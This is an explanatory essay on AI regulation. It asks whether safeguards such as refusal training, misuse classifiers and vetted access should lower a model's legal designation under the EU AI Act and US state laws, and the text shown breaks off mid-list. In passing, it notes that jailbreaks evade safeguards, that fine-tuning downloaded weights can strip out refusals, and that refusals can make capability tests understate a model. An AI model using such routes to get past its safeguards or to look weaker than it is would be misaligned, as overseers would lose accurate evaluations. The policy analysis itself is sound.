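# Whether safeguards and release mode should lower an AI model's regulatory designation

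## Designation, safeguards and release mode explained

AI laws increasingly sort models into classes and place heavier duties on the developers of models in the upper class. A model's legal class is its designation. The European Union calls its upper class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For other general-purpose models, the duties mostly concern documentation and copyright.

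Models usually enter the upper class through a compute trigger, which designates a model once its training has used more than a set number of calculations. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's trigger is 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10^26. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted on the most powerful models.

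A number of this kind does not reflect the model's safeguards or its release mode, both of which matter a good deal to the risk. Safeguards are any measures meant to stop a capable model from causing harm. Release mode is how people get access to the model. A developer can keep a model for internal use, open it to vetted users, offer it to the public through an interface, or publish its weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. A developer that has spent heavily on safeguards, or that gives only a few hundred vetted customers access, may reasonably ask for regulatory credit, which here means a lighter designation or lighter duties in exchange for safeguards that the developer has shown to work.

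### Why regulators count computation

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of planning, so developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should therefore estimate compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A regulator can then know about a model months before anyone can test it.

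A model's training compute is also hard to dispute. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare it to the distance a car has traveled. It can be measured without a theory of what makes a model dangerous. It is hard to manipulate as well. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), point out that a developer might adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting training compute while using the same methods generally reduces capability.

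Even a figure that is hard to argue with may be unverified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes all rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them.

The last advantage of compute is that it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring better performance on real tasks, and a model that performs better can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these three links between compute and risk is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

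Training compute may be becoming a cruder measure of capability. In a joint 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believe is GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, so it would barely raise the model's FLOP count, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. The compute figures are the writers' estimates, since OpenAI has not published them. They still consider compute useful for picking out which models deserve a closer look, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the biggest spenders.

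The threshold can also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. As of April, the Commission had not committed to changing it.

### The estimate for one model

For a standard large language model the arithmetic is short:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads in training. The six in the formula comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The formula fits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

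Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the old American one. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, all of which is above the EU threshold.

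A developer can check the result against hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, the computing would cost about $36 million. This cost is part of the appeal for regulators, because a threshold this high does not affect most universities and small firms.

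### One model, released three ways

Suppose the developer of this model can release it in any of three forms. In the first, it publishes the weights with no restrictions. In the second, it offers a public API, which lets people use the model over the network without receiving the weights. It also adds refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, and misuse classifiers, which are separate automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In the third, it gives access only to vetted users, such as hospitals, security firms and university laboratories that have proved who they are.

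The count is 3.6 × 10^25 for the first of these releases and no lower for the other two, although most people would expect the three to carry quite different risks.

If anything, safeguards raise a model's compute total. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, and the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes directly to such changes. The increase is tiny, because all of a model's fine-tuning (the further training that follows the main run) usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run, according to Heim and Koessler. Even if refusal training used that whole 1%, the total would go from 3.60 to 3.64 × 10^25, and the developer would still report 3.6 because the Commission asks for two significant figures. In principle, refusal training could push a model from just below the threshold to above it, but this hardly matters given the 30% error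 margin.

The classifiers add nothing to the compute total. They are separate models, so training them does not change the main model's parameters, and the Commission's list of what developers may leave out includes auxiliary models as well as safety testing. Running a classifier uses compute on every request, but this is inference, the computation a model does in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing trigger regimes and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference. It treats compute triggers as useful for pre-screening models at the training stage, but not as a substitute for rules about what happens afterward.

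### Where safeguards act, and who can remove them

Refusal training builds a safeguard into a model's weights. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too, but can also train the model further, which can undo them. An API user cannot change the weights and has to look for a jailbreak instead, which is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to block.

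Misuse classifiers are separate from the model and run on the developer's servers. One may check a request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. Users can try to evade the classifiers but cannot switch them off. The developer can switch them off quickly, for everyone or for a single customer, without retraining anything. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, the classifiers remain on the developer's servers and do not screen copies of the model run elsewhere.

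Other safeguards, such as identity checks, usage limits, monitoring and bans, apply to user accounts. Monitoring can catch a pattern that no single request reveals, such as forty harmless-looking chemistry questions that add up to a recipe. Users get around these measures by opening new accounts or borrowing someone else's, and the developer can relax them at any time. They don't apply to a downloaded model, which users can run without an account.

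Heim and Koessler define the "model" as the weights and source code, and the "system" as everything beyond that, including the API. By that definition, refusal training is the only safeguard that belongs to the model, while classifiers and account controls belong to the system. A compute trigger, however, designates the model. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty with giving credit for safeguards, because a regulator that credits a model for its classifiers is crediting something the developer can detach from it.

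Tiered access is a release mode in which a developer gives different users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are. A vetted security firm may well get a version with some of the filters turned off, because it needs to study attacks. The most restricted release can therefore have the weakest safeguards around the model, with vetting providing most of the protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that current legal triggers and developers' own safety frameworks both set out what developers must do as capability rises, but barely address who may obtain the capability.

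### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The three releases have the same inherent risk because they use the same underlying model, but their residual risks differ.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and most of the safeguards above reduce the likelihood. In a hypothetical case, an unguarded model would give serious help to 200 would-be attackers in a year, and classifiers and account checks would bring this down to four. The residual risk would then be far below the inherent risk, but each of the four attacks could do as much damage as before. The figure of four also holds only while the safeguards stay on. For the open-weight release it would be much closer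 to 200, since the people most eager to misuse the model are also the most likely to strip out its refusals.

Policymakers have used both inherent and residual risk. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments said they meant to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", which is inherent risk. Companies that signed a parallel set of commitments gave themselves more flexibility by listing existing safeguards among the factors that could define a threshold. The EU's AI Act applies a residual test in a separate part of the law, on high-risk AI systems, where the risk left after mitigation must be acceptable.

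Residual risk is hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide but take more work. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for a decision, but they are still "highly unreliable". Giving a model credit for its safeguards requires a direct estimate of risk, or at least test results that can stand in for one.

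### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute triggers for a limited purpose. Their rule of thumb is that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome or final ones should wait for a better measure. Since compute is crude, it should serve as an "initial filter" to select models for closer scrutiny and exclude the great majority. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, plus a few precautions such as strong security during training. The evaluation results, rather than compute alone, should then determine which mitigations the developer needs, and precautions that prove unnecessary can lapse.

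Other fields also use thresholds to decide who must assess their risks. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The user count doesn't determine what a platform has to fix.

Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can get relief if a closer look finds the model less capable than its compute suggested. That closer look is mainly a test of capability, and they want the testers to fine-tune and otherwise enhance the model to bring out everything it can do. Refusals and filters would not improve the result of such a test. Their argument does not settle whether a capable model with good safeguards should get relief too.

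### Where credit could attach

A developer estimates compute before training, when there is no model to test and no safeguard to show. Unless the regulator accepts promises, it can give credit for safeguards only later, by changing the model's existing designation or the duties attached to it.

A lighter designation takes the model out of the upper class and removes every duty specific to that class, including those that have little to do with misuse by customers, such as protecting the weights from theft. Lighter duties, by contrast, keep the model in the upper class and adjust particular requirements. For example, the regulator might accept less frequent evaluations of a known misuse risk while incident reporting and security requirements stay the same.

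A lawmaker therefore has three options. If the law gives no credit, all three releases of the invented model have the same designation and duties, and safeguards matter only as a means of fulfilling those duties. If it gives credit against duties, all three releases keep the designation, but the developer of the API or vetted release can have fewer duties if it shows that its safeguards work. The developer that published the weights would find that much harder to show. If the law gives credit against designation, the API or vetted release could leave the upper class, and the regulator would lose the incident reports from which it might have learned that the safeguards had stopped working.

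## What present law lets a developer argue

The EU's AI Act lets developers contest a model's place in the upper regulatory class by arguing that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a capable model out of the class. California and New York have no comparable procedure, and their triggers do not depend on safeguards either.

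### How a model enters the upper class

A model can enter the class in two ways under Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). It enters automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

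Under the automatic route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This compute threshold is legally only evidence of capability, so a developer can try to rebut the presumption with better evidence.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer submits any argument against classification with that notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026. It may therefore have to make its case before it has trained the model.

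Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that contests its model's classification must keep meeting its obligations until the Commission notifies it that it has accepted the developer's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, so a developer with a winning case could still spend months evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the weights.

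Staying silent is also risky for a developer, because the Commission can designate a model that it should have been notified of and fine the developer for failing to notify it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, require mitigations, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It lists these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says there that it prefers to start with technical discussions.

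### What the Commission accepts as evidence

Article 52(2) lets a developer show that, exceptionally, its model "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". The developer bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities.

For this the European Commission expects information about what the model can do, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, the developer can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises developers to include anything else that bears on capability. Its examples are:

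- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the developer curated and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it is likely to use, and its expected context length (how much text it can take in at once)

Nothing on this list concerns who will get access to the model or what filters will surround it.

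The developer faces a high bar because its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The further a model's compute exceeds the threshold, the more the excess counts against the developer. The case would be harder to make for the invented model from the previous section, at 3.6 times the threshold, than for one at 1.1 times. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for whatever it decides.

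The standard also moves over time, because the Commission compares a model with "the most advanced models" as of the date of notification. This helps developers that are some way behind the leaders. Suppose the best models score about 90% on a set of hard tests when the invented model's developer notifies the Commission, and the developer forecasts 60% for its own. If it can explain the gap, perhaps by an older architecture and a poorly selected data set, it has a plausible case. Its case is the same whether it plans to publish the weights, sell API access or admit only vetted users.

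However, a model trained to refuse questions about explosives may score low on a chemistry test that it could have passed. The Commission's instructions for contesting a classification give no method for telling a refusal from a lack of knowledge. Fine-tuning the model before the test, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would usually reveal the difference. A developer that offered the raw score as proof of low capability would in effect be asking for credit for a safeguard. The Commission could reopen its decision if it later found the information misleading.

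### Paragraph 40

A developer might instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that developers may argue that a model does not present systemic risks "for other reasons".

In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the European Commission rules out the most obvious of those reasons. It considers that "mitigations already or planned to be implemented are not suitable grounds" for excluding a model from the class. In its view, a model with such mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the developer must continuously assess and mitigate. But the developer can use the same mitigations to help meet its duty to reduce systemic risk under Article 55(1).

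So the EU gives no credit against designation, but its position on duties is less clear. Safeguards are a way to perform the duty to mitigate, and they do not reduce the number of duties. But the Commission says that a developer's measures should be proportionate to the systemic risks. A developer with strong safeguards could reasonably argue that it needs less additional work than one with weak safeguards, though both remain in the upper class with the same obligations.

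It is hard to say what other reasons remain. The guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities but still falls outside the class. A possible example is a model that excels at one harmless subject and is poor at everything else. But that model might not count as general-purpose, since the Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess.

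A developer could challenge paragraph 40 because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics" and does not mention mitigations. Refusal training changes the weights, so a developer could call it a characteristic of the model. Classifiers and account checks would be much harder to describe that way because they are separate from the model. Even for refusal training, the argument looks weak because the Act requires mitigation from developers whose models are already in the class. The developer would also have to meet the full duties during the challenge, unless a court suspended them.

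### Is filtered training data a safeguard?

Data filtering is hard to classify under this scheme. A developer might remove papers on making viruses more dangerous from the training data so that the model never learns the material. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, which suggests that filtering is legitimate evidence. But the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation.

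The two can be reconciled by looking at what the developer is trying to prove. Paragraph 40 covers developers that concede that their model has high-impact capabilities but say the risk is under control. If filtering the training data has left the whole model clearly behind the leading ones, the developer need not concede this and can report the weaker results as a fact about capability. Its motive for filtering should not matter, because a company that left out virology papers for safety reasons may have built much the same model as one that could not afford the journal subscriptions.

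Narrow filtering will seldom have so large an effect, because the comparison is with the most advanced models in general. A model that lacks knowledge of virology may still match them in programming, mathematics and planning. Its developer would then have to argue that the missing knowledge makes an otherwise advanced model safe, which is an argument from mitigation that paragraph 40 appears to exclude.

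Filtering papers out of the training data has an advantage over a misuse classifier, because the developer cannot switch it off after release and it stays with the weights if someone steals them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model on the missing papers, and a model with a search tool may be able to look them up. Testers would need to try both to find out how much protection the filtering gives. They cannot do so before training, which is when many developers have to notify the Commission. A scaling analysis is not much help either, because it forecasts general performance, not whether the model will lack a particular skill.

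### Where release mode comes in

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model regardless of how the developer places it on the market, so restricting a release to vetted users does not take the model outside the rules. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that even a model a company never releases may be covered. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models in the upper class.

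Release mode matters more when the European Commission designates a model by its own decision. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which do not include safeguards. The first four, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Another covers the model's evaluated capabilities, and the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive here. The last two concern reach, roughly how many people and businesses use the model.

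*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) quotes both reach criteria. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The law presumes such an impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users.

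Suppose a developer trains a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sells access to 12,000 European businesses. The compute presumption does not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model, with its reach as one of the grounds. If the developer served only 500 vetted firms, the presumption about reach would not apply either. The same customer list would not help the developer of the invented model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because that model is already in the class due to its compute, and limited reach does not rebut a presumption about capability.

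This asymmetry has a reasonable basis. Röttger and colleagues, who wrote as outside experts and not for the Commission, link reach mainly to the gradual effects of bias and misinformation across millions of conversations. They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A very capable model with few users is different, because a single user could do enormous damage with it.

Röttger and colleagues propose that any company serving a model to many people should report its monthly users, and that the regulator should add up the totals for each model. The count would leave out individuals who run a downloaded model for themselves. The researchers expect there to be too few of these users to matter, but omitting them would tend to make open-weight models look less widely used than they are.

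A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no similar right to a developer whose model is in the systemic-risk class because of its compute. The Commission has not said whether new safeguards could justify a reassessment, but it would have to apply the Annex XIII criteria, so a fall in the number of users looks like a better argument than an improved classifier.

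The Act leaves the Commission some room to consider release mode when it sets thresholds for all developers. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows the thresholds to reflect a model's release mode or how many people it could affect. The Commission might, for example, set a higher compute threshold for models available only through an API. But an individual developer cannot rely on the recital to get its own model reclassified.

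### The review of the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. A change seemed to be on its agenda in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update. No decision was easy to find in early December.

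A new threshold could do more for many developers than any argument under Article 52. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the invented model would lose the presumption in all three of its releases, including the one with no restrictions, without any test of its safeguards. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend reviewing the threshold regularly to keep it effective.

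A developer preparing a case has no obvious precedent to follow. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list was easy to find, nor was any announcement that the Commission had designated a model under Annex XIII or removed one from the class. This is only weak evidence that there have been no such decisions, because the Commission can handle a developer's arguments privately.

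The Commission's visible actions have concerned the duties of developers inside the class. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response.

### Triggers in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models. A developer should check its definitions separately, since small differences in how a law counts compute or revenue can decide whether it applies.

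At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the invented model would fall below the California and New York thresholds however its developer released it. With three times the compute, it would exceed both, and no safeguard would change that. Neither state has an equivalent of Article 52(2), so the developer could not avoid coverage by showing that the model was weak for its training compute. The two laws mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents, so coverage is less harsh than it sounds. Release mode does affect the timing of one duty in California, where a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model to others.

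| Law | Trigger | Can safeguards or release mode change it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic route | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | No, in the Commission's view, though evidence of lower capability can |
| EU AI Act, Commission decision | Annex XIII criteria, including reach | Safeguards are not a criterion; a narrower release can reduce reach |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
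| New York, RAISE Act | The same figures as California | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | Depends on how the testers treat safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer's revenue and spending | No |

The federal government's Executive Order 14409 instead relies on a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capability. Under a test like this, a small model with strong hacking skills can score higher than a much larger one without them. A developer that filtered enough material on cyberattacks out of the training data might therefore lower its model's score, whereas in the EU the model's other abilities would probably keep it in the upper class.

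How much refusals affected a model's score would depend on how it was tested. If the testers used the model as released, it could score low by refusing to write attack code, even if it had the skill to write it. If they first removed the refusals, the score would be closer to the model's inherent risk. A developer would need to know which method applied to tell whether its safeguards made any difference, and the secrecy of the benchmark may make that hard to find out.

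The proposed FRONTIER Act would cover developers based on their revenue and spending. It would cover a rich company even if its latest model were harmless, and might miss a small company with a dangerous one. But regulators would not have to classify each model or argue about its capabilities. Under this kind of trigger, the law could credit safeguards only by lightening a developer's duties, because a safer model would not change the revenue and spending that determine coverage.

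## Whether a model can be exempted for safeguards the law itself requires

In paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the European Commission refuses to let mitigations take a model out of the upper class, but explains why only briefly. A fuller argument is that such an exemption would undermine itself, since the developer has its safeguards partly because the law requires them, and the exemption would remove that requirement.

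### The circle

Take the API release of the invented model, and suppose the regulator accepts good safeguards as a reason to lift the designation.

1. The model is in the upper class, so its developer has a legal duty to reduce the risk of misuse.
2. The developer meets the duty with misuse classifiers and account checks, and the risk falls.
3. Because the risk is now low, the regulator takes the model out of the class.
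4. The duty applied only to models in the class, so it lapses.
5. The developer no longer has a legal reason to keep the classifiers and checks running.

If the developer of an exempted model switches off its safeguards, the risk goes back up and the regulator has grounds to designate the model again. The risk was low because of the safeguards, so low risk doesn't justify removing them.

The problem arises at step 4, where the model leaves the class and no new duty replaces the old one. The argument therefore works only if the exemption itself imposes no duty.

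The argument also doesn't prove that the developer will drop its safeguards, since a company may keep them to avoid lawsuits or reassure business customers. But the regulator would then be relying on the company's own interests, and if those were enough, there was little reason to impose the duty.

### Attaching conditions to the exemption

The obvious fix is to exempt the model only while the developer keeps the safeguards in place. To know whether they still work, the regulator would have to require the developer to test them regularly, report failures and announce changes. The higher regulatory class already imposes most of these duties, so the exemption could easily leave the developer's obligations little changed.

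The developer might still escape duties that the conditions leave out, such as protecting the weights from theft. But misuse classifiers don't prevent theft, so the developer would be excused from a duty its safeguards don't affect while still bound by the ones they help with. This is roughly the reverse of what credit is supposed to do. With a lighter condition, such as a signed annual statement that the classifiers are still on, the developer would have less work but the regulator would learn very little.

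*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems built to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans general image generators that could foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification, if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Two equally capable generators can therefore differ in legal status because of their safeguards alone. The regulation's examples of suitable measures include refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection.

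This rule avoids the circularity because whether a developer may sell a product depends partly on its safeguards. A developer that removed its filters would risk having its product banned. But although the rule is written as a limit on a ban, it in effect requires safeguards, and it does not lighten anyone's supervision.

It also leaves regulators to decide whether safeguards are adequate, which means judging whether they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. An inspector can learn a lot about an image generator by trying the obvious prompts for an afternoon. It is much harder to judge whether a language model's filters would stop a patient expert from getting help with a biological weapon.

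### Going beyond what the law requires

A developer might point out that the law does not require some of its safeguards. For example, it might check customers' passports although no rule obliges it to. The circularity argument does not apply to those checks, because the developer would have the same reasons for them if a legal duty ended.

It still applies to everything else the developer does. In the earlier example, safeguards cut the number of would-be attackers who get serious help from 200 a year to four. Suppose the required safeguards cut it to 20 and the voluntary ones cut it by a further factor of five. The regulator exempts the model because the number is down to four. The developer may then drop the required safeguards. Even if it kept all the voluntary ones, the number would rise to 40, assuming the two sets work independently. It could also drop the voluntary ones, which were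 never required.

In the EU, it is also hard to tell which safeguards go beyond what the law requires. The AI Act imposes a general duty to mitigate systemic risks from the most capable models, but it doesn't list the filters they must have. If a developer needs the passport checks to make the risk acceptable, that duty arguably covers them already. Otherwise, the checks add little to the case for an exemption. An exemption based on extra safeguards would be easier to defend under a law with a fixed list of required measures, but it would still depend on the safeguards that the developer is most free to drop.

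### Relying on what the model cannot do

If a model cannot give useful help with a weapon, its developer has no need for a filter to block such help, so the model is no more dangerous in this respect if the legal duty to maintain safeguards ends. Exempting a model because it lacks a capability therefore avoids the circularity of exempting it for safeguards the law requires. The reasoning resembles the low-capability argument that EU law already accepts.

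The drawback is that few developers of leading models can benefit, as with narrow data filtering. A missing capability also lowers the model's inherent risk, so exempting the model for it isn't credit for safeguards in the usual sense. Because later training or a new tool could add the capability, an exemption should cover only the version the regulator assessed and end when the developer substantially changes it.

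A restricted release is not permanent in this way, because a developer with 500 vetted customers today can open the model to the public next month. Publishing the weights is the only release decision the developer cannot reverse.

### Lighter duties under the same designation

A regulator can avoid this circularity by keeping the model in the class and crediting its safeguards against some of the developer's duties, as long as it never relaxes the duty that keeps a credited safeguard in place. For example, credit for classifiers could reduce how often outsiders test them, but could not remove the duty to run them or to report their failures. Even so, with less frequent testing, the regulator may learn of a problem later. The relief is also modest, because the developer keeps the designation and most of the work.

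The July amendments include a similar arrangement for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's duties it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. The systems stay in the high-risk class, and the overall level of protection must not fall. In this arrangement, product law requires the substitute protection. Usually no other law requires a developer to use its own classifiers, so a rule that gives credit for them would have to require them itself.

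### Human oversight in the high-risk rules

The Commission has had to answer a very similar question about high-risk AI systems, a separate class under the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For many systems, such as software for scoring job applicants, high-risk status depends on what the provider (usually the developer) intends them for. The provider of such software might object that a recruiter reads every score and makes the final decision.

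Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a recruiter review the software's output does not change its risk class, because the software's purpose stays the same. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight is a consequence of the classification. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

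Letting oversight take the software out of the class would be circular, though the Commission does not describe it that way. The provider would no longer have a legal duty to design for oversight. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The duties do not apply to this kind of system until December 2027.

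A human reviewer does not change the class of a high-risk system, even though the Commission assesses linked AI components together as one system and considers the conditions in which people will use it. The distinction between models and systems therefore does not explain this rule, though it might have explained paragraph 40, since the law designates a model and classifiers are separate from it.

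The European Commission treats some safeguards as a reason for more regulation in the product safety part of the draft. An AI system meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety counts as a "safety component", for instance if it triggers a safe stop when conditions become dangerous. If the product it is part of also needs an outside safety assessment, the AI system is high-risk. Software that only adjusts a heating schedule to save energy is not a safety component, because a failure would mean discomfort or a bigger bill.

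A chatbot's misuse filter would not normally fall under these product rules, but their reasoning applies to it fairly well. Checking whether a filter works matters more when the filter prevents more harm.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Some features of a system's use do take it out of the high-risk class. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk because of its purpose, if the system is meant only to do one of the following:

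- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is proper human review
- prepare for an assessment

A system that profiles people stays in the class regardless.

Most of these exceptions are for systems that do less, whether or not anyone supervises them. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that ranks the applicants cannot. LexBlog (2026) reports that a tool may qualify if it writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has already chosen, but not if it works out the qualifications itself. Gowling WLG (2026), a law firm, warns businesses that disclaiming high-risk use will not help if customers are realistically going to use the system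 that way.

The exception for detecting patterns comes closer to giving credit for a safeguard. A public authority might use software to compare finished benefit decisions with earlier ones and flag discrepancies. An official may then change a decision, but only after a review that the European Commission says should be "meaningful and comprehensive". Human review therefore helps keep this software out of the class, which shows that a safeguard can affect classification.

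The review is part of the condition, so software meant to work without review does not qualify. A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the assessment if they ask. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The July amendments kept the documentation and registration duties but simplified registration.

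This is a partial model for regulatory credit. The provider assesses its own system. Its two continuing duties concern records, and neither requires it to check a year later that officials still review the flags properly. No one separately assesses the risk of a system that meets one of the conditions, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

That may be tolerable for software that flags odd benefit decisions, but it would be a bad tradeoff for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Legislators also made their own job easier by choosing a few recognizable kinds of task. Checking whether a model has effective safeguards is much harder than checking whether it sorts documents into folders.

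### The same label for careful and careless developers

If the law classifies models by inherent risk alone, a careful developer and a careless one get the same label. Suppose their models are equally capable, but one developer's safeguards let four would-be attackers a year get serious help and the other's let 200. Both models are in the systemic-risk class, so a customer or insurer who sees only the label can't tell them apart. The careful developer can fairly complain that its label reflects what the model would do if a less careful developer ran it. It may also have less incentive to improve its safeguards.

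This is the best objection to the circularity argument, because a stable classification may not be worth having if it ignores the risk people actually face. The same objection could be made to some nuclear safety rules, which classify a facility by its hazard before counting its safety systems.

The usual defense, also given for using compute as a first filter, is that the label only determines which developers must report their test results. Once both have reported, the regulator can tell them apart and act against the careless one.

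This is a good answer when a model is new. It is less satisfying three years later, when the careful developer has a long record of good test results but the same workload as a newcomer. Lighter duties could reduce that workload. The regulator could address the label by publishing a separate rating of each model's safeguards next to its designation, if it had a reliable way to measure them.

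## How developers' own frameworks tie safeguards to capability levels

The leading AI developers faced a similar problem when they wrote their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will handle severe risks from their models. Most of them assign a model a level based on what it could do without safeguards. They then look at its safeguards to decide whether to release it, so good safeguards can get a model released without lowering its level.

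### Capability first, safeguards second

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The usual procedure has four steps:

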